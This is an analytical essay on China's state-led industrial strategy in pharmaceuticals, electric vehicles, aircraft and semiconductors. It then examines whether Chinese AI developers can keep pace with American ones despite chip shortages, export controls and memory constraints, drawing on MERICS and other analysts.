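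China had only about 4.8 percent of the global biotechnology market in 2024, compared with 35 percent for the United States and 31 percent for Europe. In medicine, the main reason for this small share is that the government keeps drugs cheap. New drugs added to the public insurance list between 2019 and 2024 had their prices cut by an average of 50 to 65 percent. "Don't give me subsidies, give me a market," one industry insider told the Chinese magazine Caixin. With less to earn at home, leading Chinese drug companies put about 10 percent of revenue into research, roughly half the share at their Western competitors. Many sell the rights to their best discoveries to foreign companies, which can pay for large trials.

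The insider's complaint fits Brown's general view that Beijing supports supply and neglects demand. But the case also complicates that view, because low drug prices help patients and the public insurance system at the expense of company profits, the reverse of the bias towards industry that Brown describes elsewhere.

A protected home market has helped the Chinese manufacturer MGI sell more genetic sequencing machines in China, but it has not ended the dominance of its American rival Illumina abroad. MGI's share of the Chinese market rose to 47 percent in 2024, while Illumina's fell from 59 percent in 2020 to 26.5 percent. Illumina still had about 90 percent of the US and European markets.

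### Why the results differ so much between industries

Kennedy compared industries by whether Chinese companies had succeeded and whether they had disrupted the global industry. He based his judgements on statistics, policy documents and several years of interviews, and examined four industries closely. He classed pharmaceuticals as a success with little disruption, electric vehicles as a disruptive success, commercial aircraft as a failure with little disruption, and advanced chips as a disruptive failure.

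Spending alone does not explain these differences. Electric vehicles received at least $231 billion in state support by 2023. Commercial aircraft were also a priority for decades but made little progress. By the end of 2024, the state-owned manufacturer COMAC had delivered 16 of its C919 airliners, fewer than Boeing or Airbus makes in a month, and most of the aircraft's components were foreign. Chinese drug companies did much better, making up 20 of the world's top 50 developers of innovative drugs in 2024, up from five in 2020.

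In Kennedy's account, private companies were essential to both successes. The drug industry also drew on foreign-trained scientists and foreign partners, while carmakers could learn from building and selling millions of vehicles. Aircraft makers are large state enterprises with close ties to the military, and they produce too few aircraft to learn as quickly. He expects such differences between industries to last.

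Kennedy's findings support the claim that Beijing's strategy is uncertain more than the claim that it is costly. Support for electric vehicles fell from 42 percent of the value of sales in 2009–2017 to 11 percent in 2023, as the industry outgrew its subsidies. Kennedy still agrees with Brown that high-tech progress has not raised China's overall growth, but he also argues that it has directly increased the country's international power. A leadership that wants security as well as growth might accept a poor economic return in exchange for that power, which makes the strategy harder to judge by productivity alone.

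Hao Chen sees the same fierce competition developing among Chinese makers of AI-controlled humanoid robots, several of which have already produced more than 1,000 units. If they solve the remaining technical problems, he thinks the industry could repeat the pattern of electric vehicles and solar panels, with falling prices, overcapacity and a surge in exports. He adds that much depends on how hard the central government pushes.

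### What works in Beijing's favour

Mischer and Brown name several conditions that help the leadership pursue its plan, and they do not predict a crisis. Inconsistent US policy and hesitation in Europe give China room to manoeuvre. Exports provided around 30 percent of economic growth in 2025, and China can still buy many of the foreign technologies it needs. The political system also lets the leadership direct the economy centrally and limit resistance.

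They think these advantages could do long-term harm by making reform less urgent. Raising household incomes would mean taking money from companies, local governments or wealthier taxpayers. As long as foreign customers buy what Chinese households cannot afford, the leadership can put off that conflict and still reach its growth targets. The longer it waits, the more heavily factories depend on foreign demand, and the more an ageing population raises the cost of better pensions and healthcare.

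Other governments could force a decision by closing their markets. Brown noted in February that 52 of the world's 70 largest economies, including the EU's 27 members, took steps in 2025 to protect selected industries. China's trade surplus still grew by 20 percent that year, to a record $1.2 trillion.

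## Whether Chinese AI can keep pace with limited hardware

For Chinese AI, "keeping pace" can mean matching the best American models, offering good models at low prices, or spreading AI through the economy. Matching the best models takes very large numbers of advanced chips. A cheaper model may need fewer chips to train, but its developer still needs many to serve millions of users. Factories and clinics can often use smaller models, and some of their obstacles to adopting AI have little to do with chips.

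### What Brown has written about AI hardware

Brown has written more about the materials and tools behind Chinese chips than about the ranking of AI models. In their July 2026 MERICS report, he and Mischer count continued access to foreign technology among China's advantages, citing high-purity silicon, the raw material for chip wafers, and electronic design automation, the software engineers use to lay out and test a chip before production. This access is incomplete because the US controls of October 2022 also covered some design software. It also does not solve China's main problem, which is manufacturing enough advanced chips after they are designed.

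In MERICS's *China's economy in Q2* (2026), Brown and Mischer wrote that the May summit between Donald Trump and Xi gave China space to keep pursuing self-reliance. They also described a supply risk unrelated to export controls. Chipmakers need helium, and Beijing suspended helium exports to protect domestic supply during the turmoil in the Middle East.

In an October 2025 MERICS special issue, Brown listed data, communications, energy and logistics among the advantages that would help China's industry grow. He was discussing manufacturing as a whole, though data and energy are also inputs to AI. Groenewegen-Lau, writing about AI in the same issue, expected Beijing to invest in new models and advanced chips and to expand the national network of data centres. He expected the chipmaker SMIC and the technology company Huawei to be among the main beneficiaries of Beijing's wider technology programme.

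### Why chips limit AI

Developers train a large model by repeatedly adjusting billions of parameters on thousands of chips that work together for weeks or months. Once the model is public, every answer also requires computing power, so demand grows with the number of users and the length of their tasks.

Slow memory can limit a model as much as a slow processor. A chip has to read the model's parameters from memory to generate each new piece of an answer, so a fast processor with slow memory is idle much of the time. AI chips therefore use high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor.

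The number of usable chips also depends on yield, the share of chips on each wafer that work. A factory with a yield of 40 percent needs twice as many wafers as one with a yield of 80 percent to produce the same number of working chips. Large chips require more wafers, because fewer fit on each wafer and each chip is more likely to contain a defect.

Finally, developers need software to use the chips. Chang, Arcesati and Hmaidi explain in MERICS's *China’s drive toward self-reliance in artificial intelligence* (2025) that developers have written most AI models with CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. Moving a model to another company's chips means reworking code, which takes time and money.

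### The weakest layers in 2025

The three analysts examined each layer of Chinese AI, from chips up to finished models. They found it strongest at the top.

| Layer | Leading Chinese suppliers | Main weakness in July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Huawei, Cambricon, Moore Threads | Dependence on Western design software and the British ARM architecture |
| Chip manufacturing | SMIC | Too little capacity for advanced chips |
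| High-bandwidth memory | Huawei and Tongfu, still in development | No domestic source |
| Software frameworks | Baidu, Huawei | Most developers prefer PyTorch and TensorFlow |
| Models | DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu | Too few advanced chips for wide deployment |

SMIC was the only Chinese company able to make chips at 7 nanometres, the most advanced process available in the country. Every Chinese designer of AI chips competed for SMIC's 7-nanometre capacity, and Huawei had access to up to 70 percent of it. Huawei's 910C chip combines two of its older 910B processors in one package, so each 910C uses twice as much of SMIC's output as a 910B.

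Huawei sold about 200,000 AI chips in 2024. Nvidia sold more than 1 million of its H20, a weaker chip it had designed to comply with US export rules. Huawei's chips were cheaper, but they crashed often, and developers hesitated to move their models to Huawei's alternative to Nvidia's CUDA software. DeepSeek, the Hangzhou company whose R1 model drew worldwide attention in January 2025, judged Huawei's 910C chip inadequate for training.

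China's dependence on foreign frameworks, the software developers use to build and train models, is less dangerous. PyTorch and TensorFlow are open source, so Washington would find it hard to cut China off from them. A search for Huawei's framework on the Chinese code-hosting site Gitee returned 684 results, compared with more than 10,000 each for PyTorch and TensorFlow.

Chips have received the most state support, and they are also the weakest layer of China's AI industry. The government's main semiconductor fund has had three phases worth 683 billion yuan in total, while model developers have mostly received help with computing costs. Beijing spends the most on chips because they are hard to make and foreign governments restrict them. Their weakness does not by itself support Brown's doubts about state-led investment, since it does not show how Chinese chipmakers would have done without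 the money.

### Domestic chips and Nvidia's H200

By December 2025 Beijing was systematically directing companies to use Chinese AI chips. Data centres that used them could get energy subsidies, which helped offset the cost of the chips' higher power consumption. In MERICS's *Domestic substitution in AI chips*, Chang called the policy a "giant bet" that domestic technology could compete. Projected production by Huawei and SMIC was a fraction of domestic demand, and she expected the shortage to last for the near future.

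A rule on government purchasing also favours domestic products. From January 2026, officials comparing bids are to treat these products as 20 percent cheaper than they are, according to a 2025 MERICS briefing by Mischer, Brown and Esther Goreichy. A Chinese server priced at 120,000 yuan would count as 96,000 and beat a foreign one at 100,000. The rule has a transition period of three to five years and covers government purchases of all kinds of goods. It could therefore help Huawei sell to state data centres, but would do less to change what a private company such as Alibaba buys.

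The market research firm TrendForce expected domestic suppliers to have half of China's AI chip market in 2026 (*China’s CSPs and OEMs likely to Actively Procure H200*, 2025). This is compatible with Chang's much gloomier account of supply, because market share covers only the chips customers manage to buy, not those they wanted but could not get. If imports from Nvidia fall, the Chinese share rises even if Huawei makes no more chips than before.

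Memory also remains a problem. Chang reported that Chinese manufacturers were considering using large quantities of DDR5, a cheaper and slower type, in place of high-bandwidth memory. Hmaidi wrote in MERICS's *China is poised to gain as global memory makers pivot* that by June 2026 Chinese manufacturers were profiting from a global shortage of ordinary memory. South Korean and American companies had moved production to memory for AI, which left Chinese companies room to expand in older products for cars and factories. This expansion brings in money but does not supply the high-bandwidth memory that Huawei lacks.

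US policy loosened on 8 December 2025, when Washington agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip in China in return for 25 percent of the revenue, according to Wang and Delach's *Acceleration or Autonomy?*. The decision set off a debate in China over whether to buy the chips to speed up AI development or refuse them to build up domestic suppliers. Imported H200s help developers immediately but may take customers from Chinese chipmakers. Analysts quoted in Ann Cao's South China Morning Post article *Why Nvidia’s H200 is unlikely to derail chip ambitions* thought demand was large enough for both imported and domestic chips.

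In January 2026, Beijing approved orders by Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent for about 400,000 H200s while encouraging smaller companies to use domestic chips, according to MERICS's *In taking H200 chips, Beijing balances self-reliance goals with AI growth*. Chang, who wrote that comment in March, said the H200 is more than six times as powerful as the H20. By that measure, the approved orders equal at least 2.4 million H20s. That is more than double the computing power of the H20s Nvidia sold in China in 2024, if it sold close to 1 million that year. But these figures count orders rather than deliveries, and US security reviews had reportedly delayed recent exports.

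Chang called the purchases a "reality check" for China's chip ambitions, because the country's top AI companies still needed Nvidia. Some American critics of the sales also assume that these companies need Nvidia. Bresnick (2026), in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, argued that Washington might be giving up a long-term technological advantage for short-term stability with Beijing.

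### Making up for fewer chips

DeepSeek is the main example of how far careful engineering can go with limited hardware. It said it had trained R1 on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, and it combined known techniques to cut the computing needed for training and use. Outside estimates of its total stock of chips are much higher, and analysts dispute its true costs. Even so, Beijing approved orders for almost 200 times as many H200 chips as the number of H800s DeepSeek reported using for R1. Large Chinese companies clearly have enough chips for training runs of that size. It is less clear whether they have enough for much larger runs while also running experiments and serving customers.

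Open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters for others to download, also save compute, because one company can do the training and many others can build on the result. The Chinese start-up 01.AI, for instance, stopped training new models and began to sell services based on DeepSeek's. Users can also run the models on their own machines, so the developer does not have to supply all the chips.

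Some Chinese developers also favour openness on principle. In September 2026 the DeepSeek researcher Liu Shengyu wrote that everyone should have access to the most advanced AI "in an open and cheap way", as translated by Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*. Liu writes kernels, the small programs that make a chip perform calculations efficiently. He expected AI to match his work within six months to a year. If he is right, moving models from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's could cost much less and CUDA would protect Nvidia less, though SMIC's manufacturing capacity would not increase as a result.

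Chang titled her June 2026 MERICS comment on China's strategy "Wide dispersion, cheap tokens". Tokens are the pieces of text by which developers usually measure and price the use of a model. Low prices help Chinese models spread, but they are weak evidence of low costs, because a company with this many rivals may sell at a loss to win customers, as Chinese carmakers and solar manufacturers have done.

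China's electricity supply is another advantage. The country added 315 gigawatts of solar capacity in 2025, up from 216 in 2023, according to a contributor to the DigiChina forum. Huawei and others can link many weaker chips into machines that rival Nvidia's performance but use more power. Cheap electricity makes the extra power affordable. However, the method also requires more chips, which are scarcer than electricity.

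The state is also building computing infrastructure. *From "Digital Foundations" to "AI Everywhere"*, a National University of Singapore background brief by Kong and Li (2026), describes a layered system that includes a national computing network, domestic chips and the "East Data, West Computing" programme, which aims to put data centres in inland provinces with plenty of land and renewable energy. Arcesati warned in her 2024 MERICS policy brief that this megaproject would face challenges. According to the July 2025 report, for example, as much as 80 percent of newly built computing resources stood unused after local governments and companies had rushed to invest.

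Idle data centres and a chip shortage can exist together, because a cluster with weak chips or unreliable software is of little use for training a large model, however many chips it has. More spending by local governments, whose finances are already strained, would not necessarily help.

Efficiency can only help China catch up to a limited extent, because American companies can read DeepSeek's papers and apply the same techniques to far more chips. Chang, Arcesati and Hmaidi expected companies with abundant chips to keep releasing the best general-purpose models. They thought China could fall behind if it lost access to computing power or to the global open-source community, and noted that Beijing's support for open models was "not a given". Some DeepSeek employees were reportedly already under travel restrictions.

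### How far behind the best Chinese models are

In late 2026 the strongest public models are American, and the best Chinese ones are some months behind. On 10 March 2026, according to Chen, Chinese developers had seven of the top 28 models on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several test results into one score. A year earlier they had five of the top 20 on Chatbot Arena, where volunteers compare answers without knowing which model wrote them, and the highest of the five was DeepSeek's R1, in sixth place.

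Both counts give China a quarter of the leading models. This is evidence against the idea that export controls would quickly push Chinese developers out of the leading group, though it does not prove that China's position stayed the same, because the two rankings measure different things. Chinese developers also never completely lost access to foreign chips. Many used stockpiled or smuggled Nvidia chips, or rented access to them through foreign cloud services, so their results do not show how they would do with Chinese chips alone.

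A count of leading models also does not measure the gap between the best American model and the best Chinese one, because seven models near the bottom of the list would count the same as seven near the top. Public rankings omit models that developers keep for internal use.

Some analysts think the contest over the best model gets too much attention. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes Chinese developers' different priorities to both industry constraints and government policy. In *China is betting on spreading AI* (August 2026), the economist Diana Choyleva argues that China can pursue frontier AI while deploying it widely, and that this may matter more for Asia than who has the smartest new model.

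### Spreading AI through the economy

The sense of "keeping pace" closest to Brown's own work is wide use of AI. The German Marshall Fund's *China's Next Technology Push* also identifies wide use as the focus of AI policy in the 15th Five-Year Plan. Zhou Hongyi, head of the Chinese software company Qihoo 360, has suggested that companies with few chips may do best with small models trained on their own data.

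In MERICS's *Digitalization of China's auto industry + Concentrated solar power* (February 2026), Brown, Mischer and Goreichy report that the Chinese government wants carmakers and their suppliers to raise labour productivity by 10 percent between 2025 and 2027 and to shorten development and delivery times by 20 percent. The government is encouraging them to use AI in research and manufacturing.

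The car industry is among China's most advanced, yet the briefing describes basic obstacles. Many small parts makers have "dumb equipment" that cannot process complex data. Companies keep their data in separate systems, so carmakers and their suppliers cannot easily combine it. Even BYD, China's leading maker of electric cars, had reached only the third of five levels in the official assessment of smart manufacturing.

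More Nvidia chips would not fix these problems. A parts maker first needs machines that record what they are doing, and then a reason to share the data with its customers. The briefing covers only the car industry, but less advanced industries probably have the same problems, which could slow the productivity gains Xi expects from AI even if Chinese models became the best in the world.

Chips matter more for services with many users. In February 2025 the Chinese testing group SuperCLUE tested 18 Chinese platforms offering DeepSeek's R1. Many responded slowly, cut off their answers or did not respond, while two American companies offering the same model performed best. This was within weeks of R1's release, when demand was surging, and conditions have since changed. But agents that work through long tasks use far more compute than a chatbot answering a single question, so compute could run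 short again as adoption rises towards the government's target for 2030.

### Whether China met its 2025 goals

In March 2026 Zheng Shanjie, the head of China's main planning agency, said he expected AI-related industries to exceed 10 trillion yuan by 2030, according to The Strategist, the commentary site of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute. His forecast matches the 2030 target in China's 2017 AI plan, which suggests that officials consider the industry on course. Growth from the plan's 2025 target of 5 trillion yuan would have to average about 15 percent a year. But the forecast does not show whether these industries had reached 5 trillion yuan by 2025.

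China aimed for some AI technologies and applications to be world-leading by 2025. It has a good claim to have met this goal in open-weight models, where Alibaba's Qwen series regularly topped the rankings by mid-2025. Its AI chips were not world-leading, but the goal required only "some" technologies to lead. China also made progress towards its goal of a first set of AI laws. In October 2025 the legislature amended the Cybersecurity Law, mainly to encourage AI research and the use of AI in cybersecurity, though a stricter reading of the goal might require a law devoted to AI.

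Even exact industry revenue figures would be a poor measure of model capability. If a developer improves its model and halves the price, its revenue falls unless it sells at least twice as much. A company that downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own computers may pay the developer nothing.
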